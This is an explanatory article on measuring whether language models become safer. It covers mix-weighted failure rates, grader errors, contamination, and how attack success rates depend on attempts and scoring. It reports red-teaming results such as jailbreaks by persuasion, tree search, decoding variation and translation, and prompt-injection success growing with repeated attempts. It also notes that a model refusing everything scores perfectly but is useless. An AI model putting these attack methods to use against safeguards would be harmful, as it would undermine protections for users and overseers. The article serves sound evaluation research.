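# Measuring whether AI systems are getting safer when tests get harder and users change

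## Why a safety score can move when safety does not

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for unsafe behaviour before and after release. This includes giving instructions for making a weapon, producing sexual content that the company forbids, and making false statements to the user about which tools the model used. Evaluators usually report the result as a failure rate, the share of inputs on which a model gives an unsafe output. If a company publishes a rate of 0.3% for one model and 0.2% for the next, the next model is often safer. But the rate can also change because the inputs changed, the judge of the outputs changed, or the people attacking the model got better at it.

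Many safety scores come from benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems "on a fixed set of tasks". A grader decides whether each output is unsafe. The grader may be a person, but is often another language model working from written criteria. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for failures, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that succeed. Production traffic means the conversations real users have with a released model.

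Evaluators can track safety over time with three kinds of measurement. Dynamic benchmarks are tests that evaluators keep updating, usually with items that current models get wrong. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed them because fixed language tests were becoming too easy for models within a few years. Red teaming tests the model against an adversary who adapts to it. Deployment monitoring counts failures in production traffic. A newer, related method, deployment simulation, replays recent real conversations using a model that the company has not yet released.

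### A failure rate is a weighted average

Requests to a chatbot come in kinds, and a model fails far more often on some kinds than on others. Write $w_k$ for the share of requests that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ for the model's failure rate on that kind. The overall failure rate is then

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k .$$

The shares $w_k$ together make up the input mix. A developer can lower the $f_k$ by training the model better, but whoever sends the requests determines the $w_k$, or, on a benchmark, whoever wrote the items.

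Take an invented assistant that gets only two kinds of request. Ordinary requests (recipes, spreadsheet formulas) almost never go wrong: the old model fails on 0.1% of them and the new model on 0.05%. Edge-case requests, say questions about drug doses from someone who sounds distressed, are much harder, and there the old model fails on 10% and the new one on 6%. So the new model is better at both. Between the two releases, though, edge cases grow from 1% to 4% of use. The overall rates are:

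- old model, old users: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%
- new model, new users: 0.96 × 0.05% + 0.04 × 6% = 0.288%

The failure rate has risen by almost half because each thousand requests now includes four times as many edge cases. Edge cases caused about half of all failures before and now cause five-sixths of them. The increase does not come from an error in the arithmetic or a fault in the model.

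Two further, hypothetical rates clear this up. The new model would have had a rate of 0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 6% = 0.1095% with the old users. The old model would have had a rate of 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.496% with the new users.

| | Old input mix (1% edge cases) | New input mix (4% edge cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.199% | 0.496% |
| New model | 0.1095% | 0.288% |

Only the model changes down each column, and the rate falls by 45% with the old mix of users and by 42% with the new one. Only the users change across each row, and the rate rises about two and a half times. A company would normally publish the comparison from top left to bottom right, which changes both the model and the users.

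How the rise of 0.089 percentage points divides between the users and the model depends a little on which change is counted first. If the users change first, they add 0.297 points and the new model then removes 0.208. If the model changes first, it removes 0.0895 points and the users then add 0.1785. The results differ because the model's improvement prevents more failures when hard requests are common. Demographers ran into this problem long ago, since a country's death rate can rise while people of every age live longer, just because the population gets older. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the solution that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It multiplies each change in share by the average of the two failure rates, and each change in failure rate by the average of the two shares, then adds up each set of products. Here that gives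 +0.238 points for the users and −0.149 for the model. Kitagawa also had a version that keeps the overlap as a separate interaction term, which gives +0.297 for the users, −0.0895 for the model and −0.1185 for the two together. All of these splits are legitimate, which is a good reason to ask for the four numbers in the table instead of any one split.

The new model is safer, but users now encounter 2,880 failures per million requests, up from 1,990. They would encounter 4,960 if the company had kept the old model. The company needs the comparison within a column to decide whether to replace the model, and the diagonal to decide how many staff should handle complaints.

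A change in the mix can also hide a deterioration. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* applies Kitagawa's method to the rise in the country's dengue rate between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. The rate went up in every age group, which alone would have added 43.91 cases per 100,000 people. But the population had aged, and children, who have the highest rate, made up less of it. That shift subtracted 19.33, so the published rate rose by only 24.58. A chatbot's rate would also look better if it suddenly gained millions of users with homework questions. If edge cases in the invented example had shrunk from 1% to 0.5% of use, the old model's rate would have dropped by a quarter, to about 0.15%, with no change to the model.

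### Filling in the table with real conversations

The two imaginary cells can be obtained in practice, at least roughly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does it. OpenAI takes real conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. This changes the model while keeping the users fixed. To find out where its forecasts went wrong, OpenAI also kept the model fixed and changed the users, by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its predecessor's period and from its own. It then compared GPT-5.4's replayed answers with its real ones to check the replay itself, because a replayed conversation may lack the live web pages or files that the original had.

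The method has some limits that better engineering won't remove. One is that people define the kinds of request. If requests within the "edge case" kind get harder, the calculation wrongly counts the extra failures against the model. This is a real concern because *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that users' instructions tend to become more specific over time. Dividing requests into narrower kinds helps, but it leaves fewer examples in each.

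Some kinds of request also have no counterpart in earlier data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this problem for ordinary prediction models. In its example, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The paper splits such a drop into three parts. Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found difficult, people with the same recorded characteristics may be employed at different rates in the two states, and Maryland may have kinds of people that the model rarely or never saw. The states can be meaningfully compared only on people who are common in both, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess which state a person comes from and give most weight to the people whose state it can't tell. Their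 model stays fixed while the data change, but the same breakdown applies to a chatbot. When a company gives its chatbot a web browser, last year's conversations contain no requests that need the browser, so reweighting them can't provide a comparison.

A model's capabilities also partly determine who uses it and what they ask for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists people adapting to what a new model can do as a reason why inputs shift at release. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes most of the change in how a population uses chatbots to newcomers, with individual users changing rather little. If a more capable model attracts riskier requests, attributing the whole mix effect to users understates the developer's responsibility.

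### Changes in the grader and in the attackers

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows which outputs are unsafe. In reality a grader decides, and graders make two kinds of error: they miss unsafe outputs and they raise false alarms on safe ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the consequence down for attack success rates. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, the measured rate will on average be

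$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of unsafe outputs that the grader catches and FPR is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. They then imagine two systems that both truly fail on half of all attacks, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. That happens if the grader catches 76% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones on one system, against 90% and 30% on the other.

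The standard advice is to keep the grader the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, recommends using the same graders, scoring criteria and rubrics throughout, so that evaluators compare outputs rather than styles of judging. This is necessary but not enough, since the same grader produced both the 0.46 and the 0.60. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a real case in which graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of responding for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

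False alarms distort a safety score most when failures are rare. Suppose the invented company replaces a perfect grader with one that still catches every unsafe output but also flags 0.2% of the safe ones. These false alarms alone would raise the new model's measured rate from 0.288% to 0.487%, nearly what the old model would have scored on the same users.

Attackers change the score in a different way. The failure rate for ordinary users is an average over kinds of request, but a patient attacker searches for the kind with the highest $f_k$, so their success rate is closer to the maximum than to the average. Simply repeating a request can also change the score. If a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, with 160 prompts from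 another team's test. That team had reported a 31% success rate for the plain prompts with one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and counted a prompt as successful if any of the 50 responses was. They got 83%. Their grader was similar but not identical to the other team's, so the gap isn't exact, but it is large enough that an "attack success rate" is close to meaningless unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

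### Scores that improve on paper

In the reverse of the two-kinds example, the score improves while the model does not. Suppose evaluators publish a test of 1,000 edge-case requests, and the old model fails on 100 of them, or 10%. The developer trains the next model on those requests, with good answers attached, and it fails on 10, or 1%. But when somebody writes 1,000 new requests of the same sort, the new model fails on 100 of them, because it has learned only how to answer the published ones.

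Evaluators call this contamination. In the weighted average, edge cases now split into requests the model saw in training, which make up the whole test, and requests it did not see, which make up almost all of real use. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators usually guard against contamination by keeping the test questions secret. NIST has since launched an evaluation programme that keeps models from seeing the test data in advance, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

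A test can also become outdated even if no one trains on it. Suppose a new style of request appears after the test is published and grows to 2% of real use, and the model fails on 10% of those requests. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the real failure rate, which would double it in the invented example, but doesn't affect the test score because the test contains no such requests. Meanwhile, the developer keeps fixing the older failures that the test does contain, and the score approaches perfect. The test is then saturated, which NAAIMES describes as performance being "no longer a useful differentiator" between the best models. The score alone can't show whether the model is very safe or the test no longer represents real use.

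### Harder tests and harder users

When a test saturates, evaluators write harder items (OpenAI has retired its standard safety test), and the failure rate jumps. It also jumps when users bring riskier requests. Both changes move weight in the formula towards kinds with a high $f_k$, but they mean very different things.

Making a test harder doesn't change what happens to people outside the laboratory. Evaluators choose the new mix of test items, which need not resemble real use and usually isn't meant to. As long as the old model still runs, they can easily check whether the model or the test changed the score by giving both tests to both models. Kiela and colleagues describe a project on detecting hate speech that did something similar. Over four rounds, annotators wrote new messages to fool the latest model, which was then retrained. The target models scored lower on messages from later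 rounds than on those from earlier ones. But the models' error rate fell over the four rounds, and the later models were the most accurate on every round's messages. The lower scores on later messages therefore showed that the messages had become harder, even as the models improved.

When users make the inputs harder, real people receive the additional unsafe answers. Correcting for the mix of inputs is still the right way to judge the model, but a company that reports only the corrected figure omits the effect on the public. The correction is also harder to make in this case because it requires stored conversations from both periods, which the company has and outsiders mostly do not.

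The "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, come from real user conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Because OpenAI decided how many of the hard prompts to include, the failure rate on them does not estimate how often users meet a failure.

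## Stating what "safer" is supposed to mean

A model's failure rate on hand-picked hard prompts and its failure rate among ordinary users are different quantities, so anyone who calls a model safer has to say which they mean. Four such quantities are common.

| Claim | Quantity | Who chooses the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures in ordinary use | Failure rate in production traffic | Ordinary users |
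| Fewer successes for a determined attacker | Attack success rate, for a stated attacker and number of attempts | The attacker |
| Higher cost per successful attack | The attacker's total spending divided by the number of successes | The attacker, within a budget |
| Less harm in the world | Damage that would not have happened without the model | Everyone, including people who use other models |

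One of the two claims about attackers can be true while the other is false, even though they sound almost the same. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, calculates the cost per success by dividing the average spending per request by the attack success rate. Suppose an attacker spends $2 on each forbidden request to an old model and gets 60% of them answered. The new model resists for longer, so the attacker spends $40 per request and gets 66% answered. The success rate has risen, but each success now costs about $61 instead of $3.33. The success rate alone doesn't show this because, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, it counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget.

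In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report the cost of finding universal jailbreaks for leading models, meaning single attacks that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. An attack qualifies if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as biological weapons or hacking. In July 2026, finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

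Real-world harm depends on much more than a model's defences. Timm and colleagues note that someone refused by one model can look for another that will help, so the first model's refusal may prevent little harm. The damage from each success matters too. If a new model halves an attacker's chance of getting help, but that help is five times as likely to produce a working cyberattack, the expected damage is two and a half times as high. This matters now because Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet at cyber tasks. In the same document, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

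### One release, better and worse

Even within a single type of safety claim, a release can improve in some ways and get worse in others. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. It used two methods on all three. In tree search, an attacking model writes many versions of a request and develops the promising ones. In persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for instance as a question from a researcher.

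| Share of attacks that succeeded | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, child-safety requests only | 10.17% | 5.49% |

Overall, Fable 5.1 was about three times as easy to break as Fable 5. Child safety had been the most serious weakness in the institute's first round of tests, and tree search worked only about half as often on Fable 5.1 in that area. But the success rate of persuasion on the same requests rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, which left the two models almost equal on child safety with both methods combined (5.15% and 5.02%). Grok's defences changed unevenly too. Timm and colleagues' expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other field the expert found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

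Part of the difference between the Claude models comes from how often they reply. Fable 5 gave some response to 56.1% of the attacks and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among the attacks that got a response, tree search worked about equally well on the two models (9.74% and 12.07%), but persuasion still worked far better on Fable 5.1 (9.50%) than on Fable 5 (0.69%). A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score but be useless, so *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends always measuring safety together with refusals of harmless requests.

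The institute also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. It correctly argues that a stronger attacker could not explain why tree search worked less often on child-safety requests, but a newer attacker might be better at persuasion. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but the institute has not done so. It therefore stands by only the direction of the change, not its size.

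### From a score to a claim about safety

Chouldechova and colleagues set out a general framework for such comparisons in a position paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They start with a clinical trial in which researchers randomly give patients either a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. These percentages describe the people in the trial. To say anything about other patients, the researchers have to treat the percentages as estimates of survival probabilities in a wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an estimand. Calling the new treatment *better* takes a further judgement, because three-year survival might not be all that matters, and the treatment could have terrible side effects or cost too much.

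An attack success rate works the same way. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 forbidden requests, 40% describes those requests, that attack and that day's responses. A claim about safety concerns the underlying probability of success, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as $\alpha$. To define it they use a threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what goals, resources and access, and what counts as success. Theirs has three parts:

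- a success criterion $s$, which equals 1 if a response really is unsafe and 0 if it isn't;
- a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, which gives the forbidden requests that attackers make and how common each one is;
- conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover everything else, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

For an attacker who makes one attempt, the probability is then

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P); P) = 1\right],$$

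where $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $L(P)$ is the model's response to it. Evaluators can't observe $s$ or the whole of $\mathcal{D}$. They use a grader in place of $s$ and a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$, and every substitution is a chance for the score to drift away from $\alpha$.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two scores requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another, for example, would not meet this condition. Measurement validity means that each score tracks the probability it is meant to measure. A larger sample fixes neither problem, since it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

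Problems often come from the list of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten "political activities" requests from another team's test with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, seven were borderline, often because they only asked whether the model *could* do something, and two were clearly fine. The other team had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy. A model that answered harmless questions would have scored about the same.

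Conditions can matter just as much. A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Whether Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection therefore depends on where someone uses it.

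### One attempt, many attempts and the worst attack

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison concerns two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation leaves the forbidden request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Its inventors generated 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to select the most harmful one. They reported a success rate of 89%. The other attack, GCG, adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. It was tested with one response per request and had a success rate of 31%.

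If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

For $p = 1\%$ this gives 9.6% after 10 attempts and 39.5% after 50. After 392 attempts it gives the 98% mentioned earlier, since $0.99^{392} \approx 0.02$. An attack that works only 1% of the time would therefore have beaten both published scores if it got that many attempts.

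To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of trying again, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 MaliciousInstruct requests, drawing 49 responses to each request at every setting. On the 13B model, the chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20% at almost all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control for randomness). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the settings became more random.

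A higher temperature can raise the success rate over 49 tries without changing the single-try rate, because it can spread the successes over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature two requests in ten always succeed and eight never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. At a higher temperature, the two easy requests might succeed 88% of the time and the other eight 3% of the time. A single try still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but about 82% of the requests succeed at least once in 49 tries. Most of the settings had spread the risk in this way without making a typical response more dangerous. The smaller 7B chat model fits this explanation less well, because its single-response rate rose noticeably with temperature.

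The formula also tends to overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed, because real attempts aren't independent draws with one fixed probability. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some targets are much harder to break than others. If half of them could never be broken and the other half were broken in 9.4% of attempts, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but the total could never exceed 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the same slow growth in earlier jailbreak experiments, where the logarithm of the average success rate approached zero as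 a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the formula implies. Evaluators therefore need to measure success at each number of attempts instead of extrapolating from one. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's document for Opus 4.8 shows how prompt-injection success grows with repeated attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gives a single score.

Evaluators can turn a set of attempts into a score in three main ways. Suppose they try each of three attacks once on each of ten forbidden requests. Attack A works on requests 1 to 4, B works on requests 5 and 6, and C never works.

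| Scoring | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of single attempts that succeed | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| Best-of-k | Share of requests on which at least one of the k attempts succeeds (here k = 3) | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Worst-case | Success rate of the most effective single attack | 4 of 10, or 40% |

One-shot scoring suits an attack that gets only one chance, such as a malicious web page that a model visits once. Best-of-k suits a person who wants one particular answer and can keep asking. Worst-case scoring suits someone who wants a reusable jailbreak to share or sell. For worst-case scoring, evaluators should choose the strongest attack on one set of requests and score it on another, or luck will inflate the maximum. Papers use these names loosely, and Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" applied to both best-of-k and worst-case scoring.

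Switching between these scores can change which attack or model looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) attacked the open model Vicuna by repeatedly rewording requests and by wrapping them in a science-fiction story. Rewording succeeded 64% of the time and the story 32%, but rewording was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the story only one. When both were allowed up to five, rewording's success rate was 50 percentage points lower than the story's. They also cut rewording's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models under attacks hidden either in a software tool's output or in the tool's description. Ranking the models by the more dangerous of the two routes, instead of by tool output alone, reversed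 the order of 15 of the 78 pairs.

### When the grader reverses a ranking

Repeated attempts give both the model and the grader more chances to make mistakes. If a model never gives an unsafe answer but the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and those errors are independent, best-of-392 scoring gives the model an attack success rate of 98%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that something like this happens in practice. The paper collected 6,642 human judgements of outputs from four open models and used them to correct the success rates of several attacks. In one comparison, the attack that makes many slightly altered attempts had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The paper also reports that common graders did only slightly better than chance. This understates how well they do overall, because people labelled only outputs that one automated grader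 had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that any grader gets right. The correction is also rough, because it multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged outputs that are truly unsafe, even though an attack succeeds on a request if just one of its flagged outputs is truly unsafe.

The same grader can give two equally unsafe models different scores, as the earlier example of 0.46 and 0.60 showed. It can also put two models in the wrong order. Let model A truly fail on 20% of attacks and model B on 15%. The grader catches 80% of A's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of its safe ones. On B it catches 95% and wrongly flags 15%. The measured rates are

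- model A: 0.80 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 20%
- model B: 0.95 × 15% + 0.15 × 85% = 27%

and the safer model now looks clearly worse. If human reviewers have measured the error rates for each model, evaluators can undo the damage by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. For B this is (27% − 15%) / (95% − 15%) = 15%. A single error rate averaged over all models is no use for this purpose.

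Changing the grader can reverse which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT grader. Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap between graders when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack scored 96.0% with a grader that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% with a language model that checked for specific, convincing answers. They read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

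A stricter definition of "unsafe" can also change how models rank without any error by the grader. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence had five models vote on each apparent success. Opus 4.8 looked worse than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough for a success to count (10.39% against 9.91%), but Fable 5.1 looked worse when four were required (8.19% against 5.76%). Both rankings may be correct, since they use different thresholds for how bad an answer must be to count.

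### When a flawed comparison is good enough

Chouldechova and colleagues present two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Hardly any published comparison would fully meet both, but one that falls short can still support the right decision.

Results can sometimes be compared even when they come from different numbers of attempts. With the same requests, attack and grader, a model's best-of-100 attack success rate can't be lower than its one-shot rate. If model A's rate is 5% with a hundred attempts and model B's is 10% with one, A has the lower rate on both measures. This reasoning can't settle the comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG, because the attack with more attempts also had the higher success rate. A single confirmed failure disproves a claim that a model *never* does something, however the test is scored.

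Large differences in safety also show up on imprecise tests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks, applied each one's grader to the others' prompts, and ran all the combinations on 13 open models. Changing the grader typically moved a model's score more than changing the prompts did, although they call this result suggestive because the sample was small. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed always ranked among the four least safe. In the middle, one model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking. Almost any of these tests would therefore be good enough for choosing between Gemma 2 and a model without safety training, but not for helping a bank choose between two finance models.

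Evaluators can check how much grading errors would change a result. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety across countries, randomly flipped the grader's verdicts in 1,000 simulations, at error rates based on observed disagreements. The ranking of models hardly changed, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. But random flips don't imitate a grader that consistently misreads one model, so this check can't rule out the kind of error that made model B look worse above.

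Timm and colleagues' grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of safe responses in a human-checked sample, but it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below their bar for a universal jailbreak. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. That gap is probably too wide for the grader's misses to explain, so a buyer can rely on the ranking, but the results are weaker evidence that Claude Fable 5 has no universal jailbreaks.

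Even a large difference in scores doesn't show that one system is safer than another if the test measures the wrong thing. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranks 24 models by their average on nine fixed safety tests and by their results on newly generated adversarial prompts, and finds almost no relation between the two rankings (a rank correlation of −0.016, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The nine-test average mixed different abilities, and when it included only the tests of refusal, the correlation rose to 0.670.

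Whether a flawed comparison is good enough depends on what happens if it is wrong. Someone choosing between two models with similar prices and abilities loses little by relying on weak evidence that one is safer. A company that wants to remove a safeguard because the new model seems to need it less should first have a test that compares the old and new models under the same conditions.

### What a checkable claim contains

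Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, gives nine questions to ask about any success rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell and Nguyen and colleagues make overlapping recommendations, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds several for repeated attempts. Together with the four kinds of claim, they suggest that a safety claim should state:

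- which of the four quantities improved, for which kinds of harm, and compared with which earlier model;
- the exact model version, its safeguards and decoding settings, and the route by which inputs reached it;
- where the requests came from, why answering them would be unsafe, whether the developer trained on them, and how often they succeed with no attack at all;
- what the attacker knew, which tools and models they used, and how much they could spend;
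- how many attempts each request got, how different those attempts were from one another, whether the attacker stopped at the first success, and the results both per attempt and in total;
- the written definition of an unsafe answer, the grader and its threshold, and its rates of misses and false alarms for each model and attack;
- the counts behind every percentage, and how often each model refuses harmless requests.

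For example, a developer might write that, with filters on and an attack program given 100 attempts at each request, the new model helped with 12 of 400 phishing requests and the old model helped with 31. It would add that human reviewers found the grader made errors at the same rates for both models, and that both models refused about 2% of harmless requests about email. Another laboratory could repeat that test, and a reader could see that it covers only phishing and one attack program.

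## Working out how many trials a claim needs

The phishing claim above is based on 400 requests to each model. A developer can work out before testing whether 400 will be enough, which depends mainly on how rare the failures are.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the new model had helped with none of the phishing requests. A model with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

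$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation, known as the rule of three, puts the bound for 400 clean requests at 0.75%. For 520 clean prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, the bound is about 0.6%. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean trials.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no complications. AI developers need the same reminder, because a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still have no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time.

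An upper bound can also fall without any change in safety. If a company reports no failures in 520 prompts one year and none in 2,100 the next, the bound drops from about 0.6% to 0.14% just because the test got bigger. Meta reports only an upper bound on how often people see very rare kinds of forbidden posts on Facebook and Instagram, and cautions in *Prevalence* that small changes in this bound may not reflect any real change.

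### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a result should move someone between two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and fails at rate $p_u$. Under the other, it is acceptably safe and fails at a lower rate, $rp_u$. Kaur mostly uses $r = 0.5$, since safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. For $n$ trials without a failure it is

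$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n,$$

and for $n$ trials with exactly one failure it is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence either way. Kaur also measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table gives the ratio and the bits for 520 prompts. Its last two columns show the new probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50%.

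| Unsafe model's failure rate | Ratio, no failures | Ratio, one failure | Chance unsafe after no failures | Chance unsafe after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 (3.78 bits) | 0.146 (2.77 bits) | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 (0.38 bits) | 1.54 (0.63 bits) | 44% | 61% |
| 0.001% | 0.997 (0.004 bits) | 1.995 (0.996 bits) | 49.9% | 67% |

In the top row, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and a safe one two or three times. An unsafe model would therefore rarely produce a clean result. A single failure also favours the safe hypothesis, because an unsafe model would usually fail more often. In the bottom row, both models would almost certainly pass, so a pass barely helps to distinguish them. A failure would be twice as likely from the unsafe model.

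A clean result and a single failure carry equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's rate is about

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Below that rate the single failure is the stronger evidence. Kaur describes a clean sheet as outweighing a failure above it, but this is a little misleading. Above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, both results favour the safe hypothesis and don't compete at all. And if the question is whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all, one reproducible failure nearly settles it at any rate, while a clean result says very little.

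### Choosing the number of trials

A developer can turn the calculation round and ask how many clean trials would bring the likelihood ratio down to some target $\tau$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-rp_u)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

For $r = 0.5$, Kaur gives these numbers:

| Effect of a clean result on the odds | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
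| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the initial odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$, the target is $\tau = 1/(LO_0)$. A regulator who starts from even odds and sets $L = 100$ gets a target of 0.01 and should use the bottom row. AdvBench is too small to meet that target even when the unsafe rate is 1%.

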